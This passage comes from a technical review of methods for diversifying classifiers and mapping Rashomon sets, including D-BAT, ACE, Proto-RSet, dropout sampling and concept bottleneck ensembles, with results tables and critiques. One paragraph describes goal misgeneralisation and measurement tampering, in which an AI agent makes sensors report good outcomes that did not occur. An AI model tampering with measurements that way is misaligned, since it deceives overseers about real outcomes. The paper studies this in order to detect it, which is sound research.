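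In one unlabelled set, the labelling that the plain network tends to learn was wrong on every picture, and the labelling that ResNet-18 tends to learn was right on half of them. In the other set, ResNet-18's labelling was always wrong and the plain network's was right on half. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using the plain network and 56.7% using ResNet-18. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the plain network and 77.0% using ResNet-18. D-BAT's first model learns whichever labelling its network tends towards, and D-BAT works best when that labelling is wrong on every unlabelled picture.

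### Generating the unlabelled images

Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled pictures with a suitable mixture, but for many tasks nobody has such pictures. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate them instead in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They train a diffusion model on the dataset, then train a set of classifiers to predict the labels of the real pictures and to disagree on 3,000 generated ones. They report that the number of generated pictures made a negligible difference.

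*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) tests the idea on a benchmark in which every feature perfectly predicts the label. It reports about as much diversity as methods that use additional data, even though it doesn't control how varied the generated images are.

The approach requires the diffusion model to combine features in ways that never occur in its training pictures, such as a bird without the sky. A perfect copy of the training distribution would contain only pictures in which the features occur together as they do in training, and these are useless for making the classifiers disagree. Scimeca and colleagues tested diffusion models trained for different lengths of time, using training time as a rough measure of how faithfully a model reproduces the data. The mixture of generated pictures presumably matters as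 much as the mixture of real ones, and someone who doesn't control it can't know whether it suits the penalty.

### Disagreeing on only some of the pictures

Another solution is to change the penalty so that it doesn't require one particular mixture. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, let models agree on most unlabelled pictures and push them apart only where they already disagree most. The user sets a lower bound on the share of mismatched pictures, and each training step then works as follows for two heads:

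1. Both heads learn the labels of a batch of training pictures.
2. For each unlabelled picture, the program computes the probability that the first head would answer "bird" and the second "no bird", and the probability of the reverse.
3. It selects the pictures with the highest probabilities, as many as the bound requires. By default, half of them are for each kind of disagreement.
4. Both heads learn their opposing answers on the selected pictures. The other unlabelled pictures have no effect.

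Suppose the batch has ten unlabelled pictures and the bound is 20%, so the program selects one picture for each kind of disagreement. If the two heads give "bird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for one picture, the probability that the first answers "bird" and the second "no bird" is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. For a picture with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.30. The program selects the first picture and trains the heads' "bird" probabilities for it towards 1 and 0. The bound starts at zero and rises during training so that early guesses have less influence.

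Confident outline and background models have almost no penalty under this rule, as long as the share of mismatched pictures is at least the bound. The inverted copy has almost no penalty either, but unlike in D-BAT, it doesn't score better than the outline model. Daniels and colleagues also argue that training models to give definite answers moves their boundaries into the gaps between clusters of pictures, which should favour separate features over blends of two.

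They compared how well each method's two heads recovered both features on six datasets (four of pictures, one of text and a toy task), with 10% to 100% of the unlabelled examples mismatched. DivDis again had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which independently supports Benoit and colleagues. ACE with a bound of 50% beat the other methods when at least half of the examples were mismatched, but did poorly below that. With a bound of 10%, it was the best method when 10% were mismatched and got worse as the share rose. This may be because a low bound allows the two models to differ on only a few examples.

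On the original Waterbirds, which has a few mismatched training pictures, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's three-point lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is well within the variation between runs. The background column is clearer evidence that the heads used different features, because one ACE head identified the background in 90.7% of the pictures despite being trained without background labels.

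ACE still requires someone to choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues propose training with many bounds and watching the loss on held-out pictures. The loss should stay level until the bound exceeds the true share of mismatched pictures, then rise. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on realistic ones. But they knew the true shares when they set the cut-off for a "rise", so the cut-off may not carry over to other data. They also acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature, as long as they still label the training pictures correctly.

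### Several readings of one goal

Daniels and colleagues relate ACE to goal misgeneralisation, an AI safety problem in which a trained system pursues a goal that fitted its training but isn't the one its designers intended. The video game CoinRun is a common illustration. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent could learn either to get the coin or to run to the right, and it would score the same either way. Levels with the coin somewhere else correspond to mismatched pictures. Models that had learned different goals would disagree on those levels, and a person could then say which goal was intended.

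The closest experiment in the ACE paper is on measurement tampering, where an AI agent can make sensors report a good outcome that didn't happen. If a classifier is trained only on untampered measurements, its training labels fit both "the outcome was good" and "the sensors report a good outcome". ACE used language models and treated the possibly tampered examples as unlabelled. It separated real from faked good outcomes better than DivDis on both tasks. It came within a point of the best specialised method on one task and fell further behind on the other.

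On the collages, every random seed produced a classifier that relied on the digit. This is a counterexample to the objection that a special penalty may be unnecessary because different seeds already give a fairly good sample of the models that fit the data. But the objection must be partly right for ACE to work, because ACE can only strengthen disagreements that already exist between its heads.

### ImageNet without a separate unlabelled set

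Ordinary ensembles proved hard to beat when Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, applied disagreement to the 1.28 million training pictures of ImageNet. It isn't clear which unlabelled pictures would break the correlations in so varied a collection, so their method makes the models disagree on difficult training pictures instead. The D-BAT penalty for picture $n$ has the weight

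$$\alpha_n=\frac{\text{ensemble's loss on picture } n}{(\text{average loss in the batch})^2}$$

If four pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8. Early in training, every loss might be 5, which would make every weight 0.2. The penalty therefore grows as the ensemble improves, and it concentrates on the pictures the ensemble still gets wrong. Many of these are ambiguous. For example, the models disagreed about a drawing labelled "cowboy hat" that could also pass for a comic book.

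To save time, the program compares only one random pair of models per batch. The models also share a frozen vision transformer, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and only the last two layers of each model are trained. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five models' averaged predictions. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

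| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 |
| D-BAT penalty, with ImageNet-A as the unlabelled set | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| Difficult pictures, one random pair per batch | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 |
| Difficult pictures, all pairs | 85.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 |

The new method improved on both unusual test sets, but the gains disappeared when the program compared all pairs instead of random ones. The random pairing may therefore matter more than the disagreement, though the penalty's strength may also have needed adjusting for the larger number of pairs. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that random pairing sometimes made the models diverse without any penalty. The gains also depended on the backbone. With a frozen ResNet-18, the method did no better on ImageNet-R than ordinary random seeds, with both reaching 20.8%.

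Averaging the predictions of fifty models, the new method reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 38.8% for different seeds and 42.5% for varied training settings. But Rubinstein and colleagues found that the best of five models trained with the new method was no better than the best from an ordinary ensemble with varied settings, so the penalty did not help here in finding one model that relies on a better feature.

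Some of the diversity was also useless for classification. Rubinstein and colleagues used disagreement among the models to detect pictures unlike those in training. The set of models that best detected corrupted pictures gave five different answers to nearly every ordinary ImageNet photograph, with an accuracy of 1%. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), Anumasa, Shah and colleagues also improved detection by training heads to disagree, using blurred copies of satellite images. But better detection doesn't show which features the heads use.

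Waterbirds allows a more direct comparison, because the bird and the background vary independently in its test pictures. Rubinstein and colleagues trained sets of four models on it and let DivDis use separate unlabelled pictures. The best DivDis model had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 83.5% for the best model trained to disagree on difficult training pictures and 76.5% for standard training. When predictions were averaged, the method that used difficult pictures did better than DivDis, with 80.6% compared with 78.3%.

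## Rashomon sets of interpretable image models

The methods described so far train a few models to differ from one another. Another approach maps the Rashomon set itself and lets a person choose a model from it. A deep image classifier has too many weights for a complete map, so two papers from 2025 freeze much of the network and use designs whose reasoning a person can follow.

### Prototype networks

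A prototype network, or ProtoPNet, classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Its backbone turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. The next layer contains prototypes, which are vectors copied from regions of training pictures. It measures how similar each prototype is to the closest matching region of the new picture. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these similarities. A user can look at the training region each prototype came from and see, for example, that the network recognises a bird partly by a patch of sky.

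Correcting such a network normally means retraining it with extra loss terms, which is slow and may not work. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead compute a large set of good networks in advance. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes of one trained network fixed and searches only for good last layers.

With everything else fixed, training the last layer is a logistic regression, a problem in which the optimiser can reliably find the lowest loss. If $w^*$ is the best list of weights, the loss of another list $w$ is approximately

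$$\ell(w)\approx\ell(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which determine how steeply the loss rises in each direction from the minimum. The approximation has no first-order term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The weights whose approximate loss stays below a threshold $\theta$ fill an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions where changing the weights raises the loss least. In most of the experiments, $\theta$ was 1.1 times the lowest loss.

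With 200 classes and ten prototypes per class, a full last layer has 400,000 weights, so $H$ has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype count only towards its own class, which reduces the layer to 2,000 weights and $H$ to four million entries.

### Removing a prototype

To remove a prototype, the program looks for members of the set that give it a weight of zero. Suppose the class "bird" has one prototype showing sky and another showing a bird's outline. The best weight for each is 2, the lowest loss is 0.20 and the limit is 0.22. The two prototypes usually match the same pictures, so one can largely replace the other. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the sky and outline weights, the loss might be

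$$0.20+0.05a^2+0.095ab+0.05b^2$$

| Sky weight | Outline weight | Approximate loss | Within the limit of 0.22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.200 | Yes |
| 0 | 2 | 0.400 | No |
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.2195 | Yes |

Deleting the sky prototype without changing anything else doubles the loss, but also raising the outline's weight keeps the model in the set. If the prototypes had less in common, so that the middle coefficient was 0.05 instead of 0.095, the lowest possible loss without the sky prototype would be 0.35, and the program would report that no good model can omit it. In one of the paper's real examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

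Setting a prototype's weight to zero removes the prototype and cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. The intersection is another ellipsoid with one dimension fewer, so the user can keep removing prototypes this way. A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. The remaining set is then no longer an ellipsoid, so the program applies these requirements last and solves a separate optimisation problem for them.

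Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on pictures of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 combinations, while finding each starting network took 72 hours of GPU time. When they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, test accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, and each removal took a few seconds at most. They report that deleting the prototypes and refitting the rest of the last layer also preserved accuracy, so the main advantage over that simpler method is speed.

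### A user study and a skin-lesion classifier

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training picture in 100 of 200 bird classes, with a different colour for each class. They chose a network that had overfitted to the squares. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only a square. Participants recruited online had to find and remove such prototypes.

Of the 51 people who finished, the team rejected 20 for finding almost none of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes that came from pictures without squares. The other 31 removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. The team then applied each person's choices with four methods:

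| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |

The figure for ProtoPDebug has a large standard deviation, 10.4 points, because the method sometimes produced much less accurate models. It also left more prototypes that focused on squares. When the methods used the choices of one participant who had found all 27 prototypes, 21 prototypes in ProtoPDebug's model still focused on squares, compared with 7 in Proto-RSet's.

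The validation pictures contained no squares, and accuracy on them hardly changed. So the study shows that people without training in machine learning can easily remove unwanted prototypes, but not that this improved the network's recognition of birds. The team also had to raise $\theta$ to 1.2 times the lowest loss. The squares helped predict the training labels, so a network that did not use them would have a higher training loss, and a lower $\theta$ might have excluded it.

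On a dataset of skin lesions in seven categories, Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that the tenth could not be removed. When they removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

That prototype was essential only with the original set of prototypes. The team later added 25 new ones, taken from random regions of the training pictures. They could then remove all ten unwanted prototypes and nine of the new ones that showed mostly background, and accuracy was the same as at the start.

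### Sampling the set with dropout

Another way to explore the Rashomon set is to make small random changes to one trained network and keep the versions that are still accurate. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, do this with dropout, which sets a random selection of weights or units to zero. Dropout is normally used during training, but they apply it afterward. Each random draw gives a new model with very little computation.

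The dropout rate $p$ controls how much the loss rises. For linear regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, Hsu and colleagues prove that the expected rise in squared error is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\sum_n x_{ni}^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$ and $x_{ni}$ is that input's value in example $n$. (The rise is measured from a model with all its weights multiplied by $1-p$.) A dropout rate of 1% therefore costs about a ninth as much as a rate of 10%. They extend the theory to neural networks and report that the method is 20 to 5,000 times faster than alternatives such as retraining.

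They aimed to measure how often good models give conflicting answers, but dropout is less suited to finding models that use new features. In the bird example, the background model is $4x_2-2$. Dropout can delete its only feature, but it can't add the outline, $x_1$, because it only multiplies weights and the weight on $x_1$ is zero. Dropping $x_2$ from the mixed model $2x_1+2x_2-2$ leaves a model that uses the outline, but its score for a bird is then exactly 0, on the decision boundary. Dropout doesn't raise the remaining weight to compensate, as Proto-RSet would.

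### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of a picture, called concepts, such as "stripes" or "orange", and then predicts the picture's class from those concepts alone. Training it requires pictures labelled with concepts as well as classes. In *Many Ways to be Right*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train sets of these models, usually ten at a time, that are all accurate but use the concepts differently.

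The models share a frozen backbone. Each has its own adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into the backbone's layers, and its own last layers for predicting the concepts and the label. For a vision transformer, an adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the backbone's large weight matrices. Ten models together have 2.9 million trainable weights, compared with 217 million for ten separate networks. All the models train together to minimise

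$$\max_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}^{(m)}+\lambda\Big(\max_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}^{(m)}-\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}^{(m)}\Big)$$

The two maxima keep the models accurate. If three models have label losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, only the 0.5 counts, so training improves the worst model until another becomes the worst. The last term rewards models for predicting different concepts. For each model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its predicted concepts and those of the other models. The loss sets no fixed limit on how far a model may fall behind the best one, so training encourages the models to form a Rashomon set but does not check that they do.

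To measure which concepts a model uses, Feng and colleagues apply SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. This gives each model a list of concept importances, and the cosine between two lists shows how alike the models are. They also take each model's ten most important concepts and count how many different ones appear across the set. For ten models, the count is 10 if they all have the same top ten and could be as high as 100 if they have none in common. The table gives results for ten models with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs:

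| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | Pictures with different labels (%) | SHAP similarity | Concepts in any top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random seeds | 97.6 | 2.6 | 0.77 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10: dropout | 96.0 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10: separate networks with a diversity term | 97.6 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10: shared backbone with adapters | 98.1 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 49 |
| AwA2: random seeds | 93.1 | 7.6 | 0.93 | 43 |
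| AwA2: dropout | 91.4 | 6.1 | 1.00 | 19 |
| AwA2: separate networks with a diversity term | 92.6 | 7.9 | 0.16 | 67 |
| AwA2: shared backbone with adapters | 96.2 | 2.7 | 0.20 | 59 |

Models can make different predictions while relying on the same concepts. The dropout models disagreed on about twice as many CIFAR-10 labels as the adapter models did, yet all the dropout models used the concepts in almost exactly the same way. New random seeds changed concept use only moderately on CIFAR-10 and very little on AwA2. The diversity term had a large effect whether or not the models shared a backbone, so sharing mainly saves memory and computation. The adapter models' higher accuracy may come from keeping the pretrained backbone frozen, since the other methods retrained theirs.

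How much the models differ also depends on the dataset. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, SHAP similarity was 0.52 for the adapter models and 0.96 for random seeds. On celebrity faces, there were only six concepts, every model used all six, and even the adapter models had a similarity of 0.87.

These measurements describe how the models use concepts, not how they use the picture. For a photograph of a tiger, five of the models detected largely the same concepts and differed mainly in how they weighted them. One relied mostly on "meat", which tigers eat but which may not appear in the photograph. "Plankton" also received large weights, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a correlation with greenery.

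A concept's name therefore doesn't show what the network uses to detect it. Suppose a network detects both "wings" and "beak" from the blue of the sky. A classifier that uses only "wings" and another that uses only "beak" would have a SHAP similarity of zero, but both would fail on a bird away from the sky. The table gives accuracies on ordinary test pictures, which can't reveal this shared weakness, but tests like the collages could.

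### Explanations of street scenes

Feng and colleagues trained their models to differ. Spieker and colleagues measured how much explanations diverge among similarly accurate models that were not trained to differ, using the 100 tree-based models and 32 graph neural networks from their driving study. The inputs described road users' relative positions and movements, rather than pixels, with 42 features for the trees and 45 for the networks. For each scene, the researchers ranked the features by importance for every model and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical.

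The average W was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. Random rankings would average one divided by the number of models, or about 0.03 for 32 networks. The networks' 0.07 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.04 between two networks' rankings. When Spieker and colleagues counted only predictions that identified the right road user, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The networks' rise may be misleading, because W is high by chance when only one or two networks are right about a scene, and the highest value for any scene was a perfect 1.00.

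A ranking of more than 40 features includes many that hardly matter, so Spieker and colleagues also compared which features were in each model's top few. They report a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 is meant to be chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and call this reassuring. But their version of kappa assumes that two models would agree about half of the features by chance. If each model picked one top feature out of 42 at random, two models would still agree on about 95% of the features, because both would leave most of them out, and kappa would be 0.91. For a random top five, it would be 0.58. Those values alone are therefore little evidence that the models agree, although the trees' agreement held up better than the networks' as the lists got longer.

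### Ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set

Combining good models that rely on different features might give more reliable predictions. Zuin and Veloso (2025) try this on tabular data in *A 6 or a 9?*. They train 100,000 decision trees, each on a random subset of the columns, and keep those that perform about as well as a reference model. They group the remaining trees by their SHAP importances and take one from each group. They then search for columns that improve each tree without moving it into another group, and combine the resulting trees into an ensemble.

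On nine public datasets, the ensemble clearly beat the best of the other methods once, on truck failures, with an AUC of 0.911 compared with 0.888. It was within 0.005 of the best on five datasets and well behind on three. On two of those three, fewer than 0.5% of the trees had qualified for the set, which left few explanations to choose from. Grouping by explanation seemed to matter, because on one dataset ensembles with a tree from each group performed better than ensembles drawn at random from the whole set.

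A large Rashomon set can also contain little variety. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026), Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick find that the 5,497 decision trees in a Rashomon set for a home-loan dataset make only 347 different sets of predictions on the test data. On artificial data designed to allow many good models, 6,573 trees make 1,373 different sets of predictions. Before combining the trees, the researchers remove those with duplicate predictions and group the rest by similarity.

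They wanted predictions that change little when the training data change. On the home loans, the resulting ensemble cut the average share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%, the same as subbagging, a standard method that trains models on random subsets of the data. On the artificial data, the ensemble cut the average from 27.5% to 8.0%, but subbagging cut it to 3.3%. More disagreement within the set did not consistently make the ensemble more stable.

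Edelhertz and colleagues illustrate the problem with two inputs that always carry the same information. A model using one would make the same predictions as a model using the other, so averaging them would gain nothing. The outline model and the background model are such a pair as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Removing models that make duplicate predictions would discard one of them, perhaps the one that works on birds away from the sky. Grouping models by explanation, as Zuin and Veloso do, would keep both.

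### Mapping a set or pushing models apart

A gradient penalty or a disagreement penalty can reach models that standard training would not find, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no such models exist. In the 2022 collage experiments, someone who had stopped at eight models with the gradient penalty alone, rather than 128, could have wrongly concluded that no good models used the other tiles. Sampling with dropout has the same limitation, and Hsu and colleagues note that any sampled set underestimates how much predictions can conflict across the full Rashomon set. The concept-based method is also a search with this limitation, although its results are easier to interpret.

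Proto-RSet supports a stronger conclusion because its ellipsoid approximates the set of all good last layers. If the plane for a prototype doesn't intersect the ellipsoid, then every good last layer uses that prototype, as far as the approximation holds. But this applies only to last layers that fit one backbone and one list of prototypes, and the skin-lesion experiment shows how much the result can change when the list grows. Adding prototypes also can't supply a feature that the frozen backbone never learned.

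A loss threshold of 1.1 times the lowest loss would also exclude the collage classifier that relies on the vehicle tile, even if the backbone could support it, because that classifier is far less accurate than the one that relies on the digit. The gradient penalty has no such threshold, so training with it could find that classifier.

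## The cost in accuracy, and how one model is chosen or built from the set

The collage classifier that relies on the vehicle tile has low accuracy partly because of the tile and partly because of the training method. Further training can recover most of the accuracy lost to the method, but someone still has to choose which of the finished models to use.

### Where the accuracy goes

Some features predict the label better than others. The small network that Teney and colleagues used in 2022 reached 99.9% accuracy when only the digit was informative, but 68.6% when only the vehicle was. Each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct label has a probability of at most one half. With about 31% of the labels wrong, the vehicle network's average loss is therefore at least 0.22, while a digit network can have a loss below 0.01. A Rashomon set containing both networks would have to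 allow losses more than 20 times the lowest.

The gap also depends on the network. With full-size collages and features from a frozen ResNet-18, the two accuracies were 100% and 89.9%, which shrank the gap from 31 points to 10. On some tasks a gap would remain for any network. In their 2021 answers to reviewers, Teney and colleagues explain that even the best classifier based on a robust feature can make more in-domain errors than one based on a spurious feature. For example, a blue background may identify nearly every bird in the training pictures, while shapes are more often ambiguous.

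The penalties also reduce accuracy. Training minimises the sum of the prediction loss and the penalties, so it can make a model's predictions somewhat worse to bring its gradient closer to perpendicular.

Dividing a feature among several models lowers their accuracy even if the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose a bird's outline provides three cues, the beak, the wing and the tail, and each gives the right answer for 80% of pictures, with independent errors. A model that takes the majority of the three is right for about 90% of pictures. Three models that each used a different cue would be as diverse as possible, but each would be right for only 80%.

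### Masked fine-tuning

To recover accuracy, Teney and colleagues added a last stage of training, in which no two models see the same pixel of a picture:

1. Train the set with the independence loss and the on-manifold constraint.
2. For every training picture, compute each model's input gradient, and assign each pixel to the model with the largest gradient there.
3. Switch off both penalties and continue training each model on its own pixels. Fill the remaining pixels with values from other pictures in the batch.

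Suppose the gradients of two models at a four-pixel picture have entries of size (3, 1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2, 1, 0.1). The first model has the larger entry only at the first pixel, so it keeps that pixel and the second model keeps the other three. The pixels a model doesn't keep are filled with random values, which don't predict the label, so the model learns to ignore them. Filling those pixels with zeros might have been less safe, because the mask differs from picture to picture and a visible mask could itself reveal the label.

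The independence loss doesn't require models to use separate inputs. The brightness model and the edge model from earlier have an independence loss of zero although both need the same two pixels, so masked fine-tuning would deprive at least one of them of a pixel it needs. The published rule also compares raw gradient sizes, so a model with steeper scores than the others could be assigned most of the picture.

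On the collages, the step worked very well. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of eight models on each test set:

| Tile | Both penalties | After masked fine-tuning | Trained on data from the test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 85.1 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61.1 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| Average | 76.2 | 84.8 | 85.5 |

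The models had therefore found the right tiles before fine-tuning, but the penalties had kept them from using those tiles well. The clothing model gained 20 points and slightly passed the figure in the last column. Teney and colleagues call that figure an upper bound, but it is only the result of another training run. Most of the improvement came from dropping the independence loss, while dropping the on-manifold constraint alone had no significant effect. Training new models from scratch on the masked pictures gave very similar results, so the masks preserve most of what the first stage found.

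### Diversity in the pixels that models use

By the $2\varepsilon$ bound, accurate classifiers have little room to give different answers, but they can use different pixels and both be right.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, also tested the 364 three-network ImageNet ensembles described earlier on photographs altered with plasma patterns, checkerboards, water drops or lines. Differences in pixel importance were again associated with larger gains than disagreement was. But the members' average accuracy correlated with the gain more closely than either kind of diversity did, so someone assembling an ensemble from already trained networks would do best to pick accurate ones. Most of the ensembles did worse than their best member when they took a majority vote instead of averaging scores.

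These networks had all been trained separately. When Rosales and colleagues trained networks directly for differences in pixel importance, training was unstable at all five strengths they tried. The weakest setting worked until the 21st pass through the data, when the ensemble's accuracy was 63.7%. An ensemble trained for different predictions reached 76.1%, and one made of separately trained networks of different designs reached 78.2%.

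They suspect that their diversity term conflicts with the prediction loss. The form of the term may be to blame, because it rewards variance in the importance scores, which networks can increase without limit by making their gradients longer. Longer gradients don't change the squared cosine, which ignores length. The failure is therefore weak evidence against gradient penalties in general.

### Oracle selection

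Most results for gradient penalties in this literature use oracle selection, in which researchers measure every model on the labelled test pictures and report the best one. Nobody could choose a model this way in practice, because it requires the labels that the model is supposed to predict.

In 2021, Teney and colleagues also reported results that don't depend on this choice. These are accuracies in per cent for sets of 64 models, with the PACS figures averaged over the four test styles:

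| Dataset and training | Average single model | All predictions combined | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, different seeds | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Activities, gradient penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, different seeds | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

On PACS, the best penalised model is 2.2 points more accurate than a typical ordinary model. Choosing the best of 64 ordinary models already gives 0.9 of those points, so the fair comparison is between 82.9% for the best ordinary model and 84.2% for the best penalised one. The penalty also raised the average model's accuracy on both datasets, so even a model picked at random would have been more accurate on average. Teney and colleagues warn that the penalty won't always raise average accuracy. They think it did on the activity photographs because more complex models do better there.

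When the best of many models is picked by its test score, that score is also partly luck. On a test set of 2,000 pictures, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of 0.8 points. If 64 such classifiers made independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.9 points better than it is. Models trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still matter for gains of one or two points.

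According to Teney and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reviewed methods that train on some visual styles and test on another. They argue that choosing a model is as hard as fitting one, and recommend that every such method include a rule for choosing a model.

Teney and colleagues reply that training models and choosing among them can be separated completely. The oracle figure is what a perfect selection rule would achieve, even one that nobody has invented yet. They also argue that other methods have been through a similar selection, because a method that doesn't improve test accuracy rarely gets published. They cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who themselves found that the methods they tested lost their advantage without heavy tuning and early stopping based on out-of-distribution data.

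I think the separation is reasonable as long as one compares oracle figures only with other oracle figures for sets of the same size. But one can tell little from the best model's accuracy about whether anyone could find that model. A set containing every possible labelling of the test pictures would have an oracle accuracy of 100% but would be useless. If the argument about publication is right, rival figures are also too high, but that doesn't make these figures more realistic.

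A test on a second dataset gives better evidence that the chosen models didn't do well just by chance. Teney and colleagues trained models on the cartoons, photographs and sketches in PACS and picked the one that did best on the art paintings. They then used it, without further training, to detect horses and people in pictures from another dataset, VLCS. The AUC, averaged over the two classes and multiplied by 100, was 74.57 for the best ordinary model and 79.66 for the best model trained with the gradient penalty. Five simpler penalties, which don't compare models, gave between 73.51 and 76.29.

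The five-point gain is much larger than the same model's 1.1-point lead on the paintings, so luck on the paintings can't explain it. However, the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for the VLCS figures. Adding one of the simpler penalties to the gradient penalty also lowered the result back to 74.51, although accuracy on the paintings was still 86.08%, compared with 86.80% for the gradient penalty alone. High accuracy on the paintings therefore didn't reliably predict success on VLCS.

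### Choosing with a few labels

A practitioner who can label some pictures from the new conditions can use them to choose. The number of labels needed depends on how many models there are and how much they differ. Suppose the best of $M$ models is more accurate than each of the others by at least $\Delta$, and someone labels $n$ random pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

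$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le(M-1)\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With a gap of 30 points, 67 labels are enough to keep this limit at 5% for two models, and 159 are enough for 64 models. With a gap of only 5 points, 64 models would need about 5,700 labels. Choosing from a large set of models is therefore not much of a problem if one is clearly better. If several are almost as good as the best, choosing one of them instead lowers accuracy only slightly.

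For the tumour images in Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the labelled test images, fewer than 1,000, and measured the models' accuracy on them. This accuracy had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the test images. The result shows that a small sample can separate good models from bad ones, though a high correlation across widely varying models doesn't guarantee the right order among the best few.

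The labelled images should come from the hospitals where the model will be used. Teney and colleagues found that the best model for the validation hospital was usually not the best for the test hospital, even though neither hospital had supplied any training images.

Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels further by choosing which pictures to label. They score each unlabelled picture by adding up the differences between the predictions of each pair of heads. A person then labels the pictures with the highest scores, and they use the head that gets the most right. A picture's label helps to choose between two heads only if they disagree on it. When there are only two classes, exactly one of the disagreeing heads is right. If the better head is right on 90% of the disputed pictures, a single label identifies it 90% of the time, and the majority of three labels 97% of the time.

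On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the spurious feature matches every training label, DivDis with 4 labels from the new conditions did better than two other methods with 128. One of these methods added the labelled pictures to standard training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an already trained network. DivDis also trained on unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, so the number of labels wasn't the only difference. It still needed far fewer labels than the other two methods when the labelled pictures were chosen at random. On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, one well-chosen label was enough.

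Even a good selection procedure can't help if the set doesn't contain a good model. On Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Choosing the better network raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4% with the same selection procedure.

### Why one model's uncertainty is a poor guide

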